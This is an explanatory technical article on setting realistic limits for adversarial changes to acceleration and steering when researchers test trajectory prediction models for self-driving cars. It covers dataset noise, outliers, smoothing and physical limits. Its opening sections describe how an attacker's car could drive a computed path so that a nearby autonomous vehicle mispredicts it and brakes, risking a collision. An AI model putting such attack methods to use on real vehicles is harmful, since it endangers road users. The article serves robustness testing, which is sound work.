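# Setting realistic limits on adversarial changes to acceleration and steering in autonomous driving

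## What a perturbation budget limits and why an attack needs one

A perturbation budget is the set of limits on a hostile change to a model's input. Researchers make such changes to find out how badly self-driving software can fail. Often they alter a car's motion in a recorded drive, so that it accelerates a little harder or steers a little wider, and measure how this affects the forecasts a nearby self-driving car would make about the altered car. The budget limits how far the acceleration and steering can differ from the recording.

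These tests usually target a trajectory prediction model, a program (in most cases a neural network) that forecasts where nearby road users will go from where they have been. A self-driving car needs these forecasts to decide whether to brake, give way or pull out. The model takes in a short track of each road user's past positions at fixed time steps, and some models also use speed, heading or a map. It outputs a track of future positions, or several alternative tracks with a confidence for each (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*). Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used four past positions half a second apart to predict twelve future ones on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city driving, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*.

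Two scores, both in metres, measure how wrong a forecast was. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true position over all T future steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖, summed over t = 1 to T

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

Here ŷ(t) is the predicted position at step t and y(t) is the true one. A forecast that misses by 1, 2 and 3 m over three steps has an ADE of 2 m and an FDE of 3 m. Zhang and colleagues considered effects on real driving likely once the average deviation exceeds half a lane, about 1.85 m.

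### How a car can attack a forecast

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the output wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack when the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself.

An attacker can mislead an autonomous vehicle without touching its cameras or computers, because the positions of the attacker's own car are part of the vehicle's input. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, an adversarial vehicle (the one whose motion the attacker changes) drives near an ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle whose model is under test). The attacker picks a time window in the next few seconds, estimates where the surrounding traffic will be, computes a slightly altered path and has software drive the car exactly along it. The car continues straight, but the ego vehicle's model forecasts a lane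 change and the ego vehicle brakes to make room, which on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. Attackers can also target the ego vehicle's own acceleration and steering commands, which is a separate case with its own limits.

Researchers study these attacks on computers. In their review of earlier work, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) note that almost all attack methods alter a recorded drive. The threat is still an established concern in the wider field. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating trajectory prediction among the risks that arise once a machine plans its own movements.

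Attack methods differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical, and gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks. The distinction is not strict, because an attack computed on one prediction model often works on another trained on similar data, as Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*.

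A standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. In the 2025 experiments of Schumann and colleagues it started from the recorded drive with no change at all and repeated two steps a hundred times:

1. Work out in which direction a small change to the input would increase the prediction error most, and move a little that way.
2. If the result breaks a limit, move it back to the nearest point inside the limits.

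The budget enters at step 2. Without it, the largest error would simply belong to the most absurd driving.

### What the limits apply to

Many recorded drives contain only positions, but a driver controls a car through pedals and a steering wheel. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, therefore changed the control actions behind the path, meaning the acceleration and curvature at each time step, and let equations of motion turn them back into positions. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, in 1/m, and stands in for steering angle. A curvature of 0.05 1/m describes a circle with a radius of 20 m. A budget for such an attack can hold three kinds of limit:

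- An absolute limit applies to the control value that results from the change.
- A relative limit applies to the size of the change itself, measured from the recorded value.
- A position limit applies to the distance, in metres, between the changed path and the recorded one.

If a car's recorded acceleration is 1 m/s², a relative limit of 2 m/s² permits values from −1 to 3 m/s², and an absolute limit of 3 m/s² in either direction permits values from −3 to 3. Both limits have to hold, so the allowed range is −1 to 3. If the recorded value is 2.5 m/s², the relative limit alone would permit up to 4.5, but the absolute limit caps acceleration at 3, so the range is 0.5 to 3.

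Schumann and colleagues combined all three kinds of limit in 2025. They used relative limits of 2 m/s² on acceleration and 0.05 1/m on curvature, absolute limits on both, and a position limit of 0.9 m. The position limit is the space on either side of a 1.7 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane.

Position limits and control limits cannot replace each other. Suppose the points of a path are 0.1 s apart and an attack shifts one of them forward by 10 cm. To follow the new path, the car must add 10 m/s² to its acceleration at one step, subtract 20 m/s² at the next, and add 10 m/s² at the one after. A path can therefore be well within any sensible position limit and still be impossible to drive. Conversely, an extra 2 m/s² of acceleration is fairly gentle, but after 1.2 s it has put the car 1.4 m ahead of its recorded position, and the gap keeps growing.

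### The attack must be drivable

An attack that no car can perform poses no threat on the road, and the errors it causes reveal little about how the model would cope with traffic. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues tested attacks that change positions directly, using left turns recorded in a driving simulator. The altered paths stayed within 0.9 m of the recorded ones, yet they required average accelerations above 30 m/s², about three times gravity, and average curvatures of at least 20 1/m (a turning radius of 5 cm or less). Cao and colleagues put the maximum acceleration of a top sports car at about 10 m/s². The prediction errors were large, but the input lay outside the model's training data and was physically impossible for a car.

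A budget can also be too strict, since almost any model would look robust under very tight limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked for rules that meaningfully restrict attackers but still let them do damage.

### The manoeuvre must stay the same

A drivable attack can still be a bad test because ADE and FDE compare the forecast with the future in the original recording. If the altered past amounts to different driving, a different forecast may be correct but will still count as a failure. Cao and colleagues gave this as a reason for staying close to the original path, because after a large change nobody can tell whether the error comes from a weak model or from a real change in the driving.

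Schumann and colleagues describe an attack in which a car is supposed to turn left across the ego vehicle's path after moving as if it will not turn. If the attack alters only the car's past positions, the car may end up in a state from which it can no longer make the turn. The prediction that it will not turn is then correct, so the attack has not caused a prediction error.

Modest values are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a car travels at constant speed, and a model observes 1.2 s of its path and forecasts the next 1.2 s. The attack makes the car brake at 1.25 m/s² throughout the observed part, which respects the relative limit of 2 and the absolute limit of 3 from the example above. When the forecast begins, the car is 1.5 m/s slower and 0.9 m behind its recorded position, just within a 0.9 m position limit. A model that reasonably assumes the car will hold its new speed will place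 it 2.7 m short of the recorded endpoint, giving an FDE of 2.7 m. Yet the car could reach that endpoint only by accelerating at 3.75 m/s², which exceeds the budget.

So limiting changes to the observed past is not enough. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues proposed altering the future path along with the past and keeping both near the recording, so that one continuous, drivable path still completes the original manoeuvre. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues again criticised earlier work for typically comparing forecasts with futures that the car might not be able to reach from its altered past. They also reported that most leading models still lose considerable accuracy under the stricter attacks, so the weakness is real even if unconstrained attacks exaggerated its size.

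### What changes from images to driving

The term and much of the method come from image recognition. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "perturbation budget" for the largest permitted distance between an original image and its altered version, on the usual assumption that people cannot see the difference. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common budget of 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

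Human perception can't set the limit for a driven path in the same way, because only one version of the drive takes place and nobody on the road can compare the original with the altered one. A driving budget has to reflect what drivers normally do instead. A drift of half a metre within the lane may be easy to see but ordinary. A jolt of 10 cm back and forth within a fifth of a second would hardly show on a map, but no driver produces it.

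Research on images offers a warning that also applies here, which is that a bound on changes may not preserve the input's meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe preserving meaning as the purpose of such bounds in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, but they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Within a bound for which one model was provably robust, changes made by hand altered the digit people read in 88% of cases. The 8/255 budget has the same problem to a lesser degree. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

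Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. The argument applies to manoeuvres as well as digits. A position limit in metres cannot guarantee that a left turn remains a left turn. It is an approximation, and someone has to check it against the paths it allows.

### Possible, normal and hard to detect

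In this literature, "realistic" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. A path is physically possible if a real car can drive it. It is normal if human drivers drive that way. It counts as hard to detect if a monitoring system in the ego vehicle would not flag it.

Zhang and colleagues wanted their adversarial paths to obey physics and to represent normal driving "instead of ruthless driving", and they expected that such paths would not easily be detected as anomalies. But a path can meet one of these standards and fail another. Any car can make an emergency stop on an empty road, though drivers rarely do. A path can also be detected even when each of its values is ordinary. Zhang and colleagues kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within ranges taken from the data, but then noticed that their paths changed acceleration much more often than normal ones.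 They used this pattern to design a simple detector that flags a path when its acceleration varies too much.

Staying close to the original path guarantees none of these three properties. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a black-box method, sets no explicit physical limits and relies on keeping changes below 0.45 m to make the paths realistic. Its two datasets, nuScenes and Apolloscape, normally supply one position every half second. At that spacing, shifting a single point by 0.45 m implies at most 3.6 m/s² of extra acceleration, which a car can manage. At ten positions a second, the same shift would imply 90 m/s². The method may well produce drivable paths on coarse data, but partly because the positions are so far apart in time.

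Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that a person cannot notice, changes that preserve the content, and inputs that need only look genuine. An attacker on a real road only has to make the driving look genuine, because there is no original drive to stay close to. The test takes its true future from the recording, so its changes must also preserve the content. A testing budget can therefore reasonably be stricter than the limits a real attacker would face.

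The steps for setting a budget must be done in order. The first is to extract acceleration and curvature from the recorded drives and separate measurement errors from rare but real events. The second is to choose between absolute limits from physics and standards and limits at a percentile of the recorded values. Only then can the limits be applied to the attack. The last step is to check the resulting paths and report the budget alongside the model's errors.

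## Extracting clean acceleration and curvature values from recorded drives

Setting a budget for acceleration and curvature requires values of both from recorded drives, which public datasets rarely include. A recording car can measure where another car is, but not how far its driver has turned the wheel. The doctoral dissertation *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) compares three large datasets of city driving. Argoverse 1 gives only positions and timestamps for each vehicle. Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset add speed and heading, though these are estimates too. Whoever sets the budget must therefore compute acceleration and curvature from the recorded data, and the computation can turn position errors of a few centimetres into accelerations that no car could produce.

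### From positions to control actions

A kinematic model describes how a car moves without considering forces or tyre grip. In the version Schumann and colleagues used in 2025, the car has a position (x, y), a heading θ in radians and a speed v. The control action consists of an acceleration a and a curvature κ, and Δt is the time between steps.

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) · κ(t) · Δt

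x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1) · cos θ(t+1) · Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1) · sin θ(t+1) · Δt

In the second equation, v · Δt is the distance the car covers in one step, and curvature is the change of heading per metre. The inverse of the model starts from the positions and recovers the control actions:

1. Subtract each position from the next and divide by Δt. This gives the velocity in each direction, vx and vy.
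2. Take the length of this velocity as the new speed, v(t+1) = √(vx² + vy²), and its direction as the new heading θ(t+1).
3. Compute the acceleration, a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / Δt.
4. Compute the curvature, κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) / (v(t) · Δt).

Steps 3 and 4 need the previous speed and heading, which are unknown at the start of a track. Schumann and colleagues assume that both were constant over the first two time steps, since there is no earlier data to check this against. This makes the first acceleration and the first curvature exactly zero. A track of twelve positions therefore gives eleven control actions, ten of which are informative, and a track of four positions gives only two informative ones. The artificial zeros should be left out of any distribution built from these values.

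Suppose a dataset with ten positions a second puts a car at x = 0, 1.00, 2.02 and 3.06 m and at y = 0, 0, 0 and 0.02 m. The speeds over the three intervals are 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 m/s. The first acceleration is zero by assumption, and the other two are about 2 m/s². The heading is zero until the last interval, when a sideways movement of only 2 cm changes it to 0.02/1.04 = 0.019 rad. Dividing this change by the distance of 1.02 m gives a curvature of 0.019 1/m, or a turning radius of 53 m.

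Reversing needs special treatment because step 2 always yields a positive speed. When a car starts to roll backwards, its heading therefore seems to turn by 180° in one step, which at 1 m/s and 10 Hz would be a curvature of 31 1/m. To avoid this, Schumann and colleagues check whether a car that has been driving forwards now moves in a direction more than 90° from its heading. If so, they make the speed negative and keep the previous heading, so the manoeuvre appears as an ordinary deceleration through zero. Their printed formula also depends on the sign of the previous speed. Read literally, it seems to turn the car round again at the second reversing step, so it is safer to compare the direction of movement with the heading alone.

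Cao and colleagues' version of the model computes each new position from the speed and heading at the start of the step, not the end. Either choice works, but extracting the control actions and running the model forward must use the same one. A simple check is to run the extracted actions forward through the model and see whether they reproduce the recorded path.

### How small position errors become large accelerations

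Acceleration is a difference of differences. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, a dataset built from online driving videos, write it directly in terms of three neighbouring positions p:

a(t) = (p(t+1) − 2p(t) + p(t−1)) / Δt²

Suppose each recorded position has a random error with standard deviation σ, independent of the errors before and after it. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The coefficients here are 1, −2 and 1, so

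variance of a = (1 + 4 + 1) · σ² / Δt⁴

standard deviation of a = √6 · σ / Δt² ≈ 2.45 · σ / Δt²

With 5 cm of noise at 10 Hz, the standard deviation of the acceleration is 2.45 × 0.05 / 0.01, or about 12 m/s². A car cruising at constant speed would appear to brake and accelerate harder than a sports car several times a second. At 2 Hz the same noise gives 0.5 m/s², because the time step is five times as long and the formula divides by its square.

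Position errors that alternate in sign are worse than random noise. If a path lies alternately 10 cm ahead of and 10 cm behind its smooth course, the three terms add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 m. At 10 Hz, this requires an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, that changes sign at every step. This is how the position attacks tested by Schumann and colleagues could require impossible accelerations with mean shifts of only 0.12 to 0.20 m.

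Curvature is more fragile still. A sideways error changes the apparent heading by roughly the error divided by the distance travelled in the step, and step 4 then divides by that distance again:

standard deviation of κ ≈ √6 · σ / (v · Δt)²

With just 1 cm of position noise at 10 Hz, the curvature error is 0.006 1/m at 20 m/s, 0.1 1/m at 5 m/s and 2.4 1/m at 1 m/s. Schumann and colleagues set their absolute limit on curvature at 0.2 1/m, a turning radius of 5 m, and the noise alone exceeds this limit below about 3.5 m/s. When the car is at rest, the formula divides by zero.

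This effect probably explains part of the extreme curvatures in the experiment. The drivers in the simulator either turned left or waited at the crossing, so many of the cars were slow or stationary. The average curvature also did not grow with the size of the attack. An attack with a mean shift of 0.20 m produced an average of 21 1/m, while one with a mean shift of 0.12 m produced 27 1/m. The accelerations are better evidence that those paths were impossible to drive.

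One remedy is to hold the last reliable heading until the car has moved some minimum distance, such as half a metre. Another is to use lateral acceleration, v² · κ, instead of curvature at low speed. Its noise does not depend on speed, so it stays finite even when curvature does not.

None of the three datasets that Yao examined comes with figures for its measurement error, so Yao estimated the error by fitting smooth polynomial curves to five-second tracks and finding the noise level that best explained the remaining deviations. The table applies the √6 formula to these estimates. For other cars, it includes only the constant part of the noise and omits the part that grows with distance from the sensors, which for Waymo reaches 2.7 cm at 20 m.

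| Dataset (10 Hz) | Position noise, recording car | Implied acceleration noise | Position noise, other cars | Implied acceleration noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2.4 cm | 5.9 m/s² | 16.1 cm | 39 m/s² |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.2 cm | 2.9 m/s² | 4.4 cm | 11 m/s² |
| Waymo | 0.8 cm | 2.0 m/s² | 1.7 cm | 4.2 m/s² |

The implied accelerations are probably too high, since they assume independent errors. Tracking software smooths its output, so if one position is 3 cm too far forward, the next one usually is too. Errors that neighbouring positions share cancel out in the double difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring errors and 0.81 between errors two steps apart, the noise falls to about a quarter of its value for independent errors. The polynomial fit may also count some jerky driving as noise. Even so, unfiltered accelerations of other cars in Argoverse 1 are close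 to useless for setting a limit, and those in Argoverse 2 need smoothing first.

### What coarse sampling hides

A dataset with two positions per second cannot show brief changes in acceleration, even though noise shrinks with the square of the time step. The double difference of the positions gives a weighted average of the true acceleration over two time steps, which at 2 Hz is a full second.

If a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.2 s, the formula returns the full 8 m/s² at 10 Hz when the braking is centred on a recorded position. At 2 Hz it returns 2.9 m/s² at best. If the braking falls midway between two positions at 2 Hz, the formula returns two successive values of 1.6 m/s², which look like gentle braking. A swerve may not show up in 2 Hz data if the car returns to its path within half a second.

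Cao and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 against judging attacks on nuScenes by the recorded positions alone. They argued that without the correct accelerations and curvatures nobody can tell whether a path is realistic. Their attack, AdvDO, therefore starts by reconstructing a denser path:

1. Place extra points on straight lines between the recorded positions.
2. Invert the kinematic model to get a first estimate of the control actions at every point.
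3. Adjust these control actions to reduce a penalty with two parts. One part grows as the path misses the recorded positions. The other grows as heading, speed, acceleration or curvature leaves a range set in advance from vehicle dynamics.
4. Read the final control actions off the adjusted path.

Step 3 is necessary because straight lines between the recorded positions concentrate every change in speed and direction at those positions. A car accelerating steadily at 2 m/s² gains 1 m/s over half a second, but on the interpolated path it gains all of this in a single 0.1 s step. The computed acceleration is therefore 10 m/s² at that step and zero at the next four.

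The same spikes can appear by accident. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023), a software package that brings eight datasets into one format, fills gaps between positions by linear interpolation by default. Anyone who uses such a tool to convert 2 Hz data to 10 Hz should compute the accelerations before the conversion or smooth the path after it.

AdvDO's reconstruction works well for giving an attack a drivable path to start from, but it is less suitable as a source of limits. Many dense paths pass through the same few positions, and the penalty favours one that stays inside the preset range. If the driver braked harder than that range allows between two positions, the reconstruction will tend to produce milder braking. A limit computed from it would therefore partly repeat the preset range.

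### Four causes of outliers

Noise disturbs every value a little, whereas outliers are the few values far from the rest. Outliers have four main causes, and each calls for a different response.

Tracking errors arise when the software that follows a car through the sensor data loses it behind an obstacle or attaches its track to the wrong object. Yao shows an Argoverse 1 track in which such an error makes a vehicle jump to an impossible position. These errors are visible in the computed accelerations. One misplaced position produces three consecutive values in the proportion 1, −2, 1. A permanent jump of 1 m at 10 Hz produces 100 m/s² in one direction and then 100 m/s² in the other, a reversal no car can make within a tenth of a second.

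Timing errors occur when the recorded positions are correct but not evenly spaced in time. If a car travels at a steady 10 m/s and two positions are recorded 0.11 s apart, a calculation that assumes 0.10 s gives a speed of 11 m/s. This adds a false acceleration of 10 m/s², followed by an equal deceleration. A missing frame doubles the apparent speed and adds a false acceleration of 100 m/s². Dividing by the difference between the recorded timestamps, where the dataset has them, corrects these errors.

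In other cases the data are fine and the calculation is at fault. Curvature near standstill, reversing and interpolated points all cause this kind of outlier. So does a heading that passes from 180° to −180°, which is the same direction but looks like a full turn and gives a false curvature of 6.3 1/m at 10 m/s and 10 Hz. Yao also found that speed estimates for the recording car in Argoverse 2 were sometimes unstable at the beginning and end of a track. It makes sense to rule out these artefacts first, because the underlying positions may be good.

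The remaining outliers are real events. INTERACTION, a dataset recorded largely from drones, contains a minor car accident, as Ivanovic and colleagues note, and any large collection will include some emergency braking. Unlike an error, a real event lasts. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 1.9 s to stop, which at 10 Hz gives about 19 successive values of the same sign, and the car is stationary afterwards. Whether these rare events belong in the budget depends on whether it should describe what cars can do or what drivers normally do. Someone has to make that choice openly, because a rule that deletes every large value would make it without anyone noticing.

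### How common outliers are

Cao and colleagues found a maximum acceleration of over 20 m/s² in nuScenes, about twice the figure they give for a top sports car. They mention this because the search attack takes its limits from dataset statistics, and an erroneous extreme value makes those limits too loose. At 2 Hz, an acceleration of 20 m/s² corresponds to a second difference of 5 m in position, so a single wrong position would have to be off by 2.5 m. Ordinary noise could hardly cause an error that large, so a gross tracking or labelling error is more likely.

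Ivanovic and colleagues compared the full distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) across datasets. Both have long tails in Waymo, Lyft Level 5 and the Stanford Drone Dataset. Waymo and Lyft also contain speeds above 60 m/s (216 km/h), including for bicycles and pedestrians. The values in INTERACTION are tightly clustered. Its drones look straight down, which makes positions easier to measure, but drone footage does not guarantee clean values, since the Stanford dataset uses it too. Ivanovic and colleagues warn that they calculated acceleration from simple differences, which stretches the tails.

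They also counted how often vehicles exceeded 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), a common threshold for harsh driving, and found that it happened in under 1% of cases. The rate was highest in Waymo, Lyft and nuScenes, and orders of magnitude lower in INTERACTION. They treat these events as a sign of poor data quality, but some will have been real hard braking, and counting the events doesn't show which ones.

Yao also sorted the faulty tracks by cause. A track failed if its duration was wrong by half a second or more, or if the vehicle moved no more than 0.5 m in total. It also failed if a smoothed version of the path lay more than 2 m from a recorded position or needed an acceleration outside −10 to +6 m/s². The table gives the share of five-second tracks that each test removed. A track can fail several tests, so the columns can add up to more than the total.

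| Tracks | Wrong duration | Static | Implausible motion | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, other cars | 22.81% | 0% | 6.81% | 28.11% |
| Argoverse 2, other cars | 0% | 4.95% | 0.86% | 5.81% |
| Waymo, other cars | 0.01% | 1.35% | 0.05% | 1.41% |
| Argoverse 1, recording car | 22.81% | 23.95% | 0% | 42.95% |
| Argoverse 2, recording car | 0% | 20.66% | 1.18% | 21.84% |
| Waymo, recording car | 0.02% | 25.41% | 0% | 25.42% |

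Most of the discarded tracks were static or mistimed. Impossible motion is a serious problem only for other cars in Argoverse 1, where the timing is also poor. Tracks nominally 5 s long lasted between 4.81 and 25.64 s, and Yao left the dataset out of the later experiments.

The low Waymo figures apply only if users exclude the positions that the dataset flags as invalid, which mostly belong to cars that were hidden or out of range. Including those positions raises the share of other cars' tracks that are removed from 1.41% to 20.83%.

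Even when the rate of implausible motion is low, the remaining values can still be inaccurate. Yao chose wide limits to keep as much data as possible, so a false deceleration of 7 m/s² passes the test. Some tracks with timing or tracking faults also passed and later deviated from their fitted curves by more than 1 m.

Static tracks don't add extreme values, but they can skew the acceleration distribution toward zero. Ivanovic and colleagues classed 53.6% of road users in Waymo and 17.5% in nuScenes as stationary, against 0.1% in Lyft. If parked cars stay in the data, more than half of the Waymo tracks may contribute only zeros, which lowers every percentile of acceleration.

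Researchers ran checks of this kind long before the current datasets existed, mainly on NGSIM, an older American collection of vehicle trajectories. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, recount how Punzo and colleagues examined NGSIM in 2011 by comparing the raw tracks with a filtered version. They looked at the distribution of jerk, the smoothness of acceleration and the frequencies present in the motion. Such a comparison can expose motion that is internally inconsistent or physically impossible, but it cannot show that the filtered version is right, because both versions come from the same measurements.

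### Smoothing, filtering and deleting

A Savitzky-Golay filter fits a low-degree polynomial to a short window of positions, takes the value at the centre, then moves one step forward. The polynomial's second derivative gives the acceleration directly. Schumann and colleagues used this filter on their simulator data because the recorded coordinates were noisy.

The results depend heavily on the length of the window. The table below shows the results of a quadratic fit applied to 5 cm of independent noise and, separately, to the brief braking described above (8 m/s² for 0.2 s, centred on a recorded position).

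| Method | Noise in acceleration | Measured peak of an 8 m/s² stab |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz, plain double difference (3 points) | 12.2 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| 10 Hz, quadratic fit to 5 points | 2.7 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| 10 Hz, quadratic fit to 9 points | 0.6 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 Hz, plain double difference (3 points) | 0.5 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

Fitting a polynomial to nine points at 10 Hz has much the same effect as sampling at 2 Hz. Both remove nearly all the noise, but also more than half the height of a brief peak. Both preserve emergency braking that lasts two seconds, because the window fits entirely within the event. For most budgets, removing the noise is worth flattening brief peaks, since a limit on acceleration is mainly meant to reflect what a driver can sustain. But the window length and the degree of the polynomial affect the limit, so any description of the budget should include them.

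A Kalman-type smoother replaces the polynomial with a model of motion. Yao used the Rauch-Tung-Striebel version, which goes over the track twice. The forward pass predicts the next position, speed and acceleration from the current ones, then corrects the prediction towards the measurement. The size of the correction depends on how much the user trusts the model relative to the data. The backward pass revises each estimate using later measurements. Unlike a standard Savitzky-Golay filter, the method handles uneven time steps and can use recorded speeds as well as positions.

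The hard part of smoothing is choosing how much measurement error to assume. For other cars in Argoverse 1, Yao assumed position errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, far more than the 16 cm estimated later. This was reasonable because the smoother only had to find implausible tracks, and Yao says it was not meant to reconstruct the true motion. Anyone who takes acceleration values from such a smoother should assume a realistic level of error and check that known hard braking still appears in the smoothed data.

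Neither method handles gross errors well. A filter spreads a jump of several metres over the neighbouring values, making it look like a plausible swerve, so jumps must be removed before smoothing. Wang and colleagues delete tracks that fail their checks instead of repairing them. A track fails if it has very little movement, unrealistic turning or sideways drift, or abrupt changes in acceleration. They record which tracks failed and why, so they can adjust the thresholds later.

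Deleting suspicious tracks removes bad data without disguising it, but can bias the dataset. A test for abrupt changes in acceleration will catch tracking errors, but may also flag real events, such as a driver braking for a child. It is safer to delete a track because its acceleration flips sign from one step to the next than because a value is large. If only a few tracks are suspicious, someone can inspect them individually.

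### Whether processed data understates hard driving

Waymo looks like the best of these datasets, with the least noise and the fewest impossible tracks. Yao thinks the low noise is likely due to offline tracking, which uses later frames of a recording to correct earlier ones. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (not the team behind the search attack) suspect that the same processing also removes real behaviour, such as sudden braking and small sideways movements during a lane change.

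The team tested the dataset against recordings that Waymo had not processed. In January 2023, a helicopter with an 8K camera followed driverless taxis through Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona. The team extracted the paths of the taxis and surrounding traffic from the video and compared three situations with the same situations in the Waymo data. Before comparing braking and lane changes, they dropped any episode with an acceleration above 10 m/s² or a jump of more than 30 m in the gap between two cars. This removed fewer than 1% of episodes in each dataset.

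The braking comparison is the most relevant to setting limits on adversarial changes. The team had 38 episodes from Phoenix in which a taxi slowed to a stop behind another car, and 775 comparable episodes from Waymo. They measured how much each pair of episodes differed in gap, relative speed and speed, after shifting and stretching them in time to match. To correct for measurement error in the Phoenix data, they added known amounts of artificial noise and extrapolated back to zero noise. The Phoenix episodes differed more from the Waymo episodes than the Waymo episodes did from one another. A comparison of 13 Phoenix lane changes with 200 from Waymo gave a similar result. The team concluded that the Waymo data contains too few sharp decelerations and short gaps.

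The evidence from traffic lights is mixed. When one human driver followed another away from a green light, the time gaps in the two datasets did not differ significantly. However, the Waymo gaps were longer than those in an older video study of three American intersections, averaging 2.89 s against 2.31 s for the second car in the queue. These gaps depend on reaction time as well as acceleration, so they are only indirect evidence of smoothing.

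The significance test for braking makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It treated 29,450 distances between Phoenix and Waymo episodes as separate observations, although they come from only 38 Phoenix episodes and a single unusual stop affects 775 of the distances. The noise correction may also be too small. The team estimated the error in speed from distances covered over intervals that were often tens of seconds long, and this averages out the errors between one tenth of a second and the next, which are the ones that matter. Some of the apparent abruptness in Phoenix could therefore be leftover noise.

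The team acknowledges other possible explanations. The Waymo data come from several cities before 2021, and the taxis' software has changed a great deal since, so newer taxis may brake later than older ones. The Phoenix braking episodes also show how automated taxis drive, whereas a budget for an adversarial vehicle usually concerns human drivers. Isolating the effect of processing would require recording the same cars at the same time from the air and with the vehicle's own sensors, and Zhang, Chung and colleagues call for such data.

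The processed data quite likely still understate brief hard manoeuvres, because any smoothing strong enough to remove centimetre noise at 10 Hz also flattens short peaks. The long tails that Ivanovic and colleagues found in Waymo are consistent with this, since tracking failures can leave absurd values at the far end of a distribution while smoothing lowers the values of genuine hard driving just below it. Because cleaning removes the absurd values without restoring the flattened peaks, a limit computed from cleaned Waymo data is more likely to be too strict than too loose.

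## Fixed limits from physics, standards and comfort research

A fixed limit is an absolute value that stays the same for every dataset. It comes from physics, a standard or judgement, whereas a percentile limit comes from the distribution of recorded values. Published figures for acceleration alone range from 2 to about 10 m/s², largely because some describe what a car can do and others describe what passengers find comfortable.

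### What tyres, engines and steering allow

A car speeds up, brakes and corners through the friction between its tyres and the road. Leaving aside aerodynamic effects, its greatest possible acceleration is

a_max = μ · g

Here g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient, which is close to 1 on dry asphalt, lower on a wet road and around 0.2 on packed snow. The limit is therefore roughly 10 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow. The dry-road limit agrees with Cao and colleagues' figure for a top sports car.

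Braking and cornering draw on the same friction, so the limit applies to both together:

√(a_lon² + a_lat²) ≤ μ · g

The acceleration along the direction of travel is a_lon, and the sideways (lateral) acceleration is a_lat. A car cornering at 6 m/s² on a dry road can brake at no more than 7.8 m/s². A budget with separate limits of 9.8 m/s² on a_lon and a_lat would allow a combined acceleration of 13.9 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot provide.

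Engine power limits how quickly a car can speed up. An engine of power P can accelerate a car of mass m at speed v by at most P/(m · v). For a 1,500 kg car with 100 kW, that is 6.7 m/s² at 10 m/s but only 2.2 m/s² at 30 m/s, before air resistance. Engine power doesn't limit braking, so a realistic physical limit should allow stronger braking than acceleration. *SupMod Kinematic Dynamic*, a trajectorysupervisor software module that checks planned paths, uses separate engine limits for different speed ranges and checks that no turn is tighter than the car's turning radius.

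That radius depends on the wheelbase L and the angle δ of the front wheels, with curvature equal to tan δ / L. For a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a curvature of 0.2 1/m requires the wheels to turn by 29°. This is close to full lock on many cars, so 0.2 1/m is sensible as a purely geometric limit.

The equations that convert control actions into positions assume that the wheels roll without sliding sideways, which becomes less accurate as cornering forces grow. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites earlier work in which the kinematic bicycle model, the usual model in these attacks, was valid up to a lateral acceleration of 0.5 · μ · g. That is 4.9 m/s² on a dry road and half as much where μ is 0.5. Above this limit, a manoeuvre may still be possible, but the car might not follow the path the model computes. The budget for an attack that uses this model should therefore stay well below the friction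 limit in corners.

### How limits passed from one attack to the next

The fixed limits in two of the main attacks on prediction models go back to Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*. The team looked for ways to move nearby vehicles so that a complete self-driving system would fail, for example by colliding with something. They allowed each vehicle the following ranges:

- acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s²
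- curvature from −0.2 to 0.2 1/m
- a change of curvature of up to 0.05 1/m per second
- lateral acceleration from −3 to 3 m/s²

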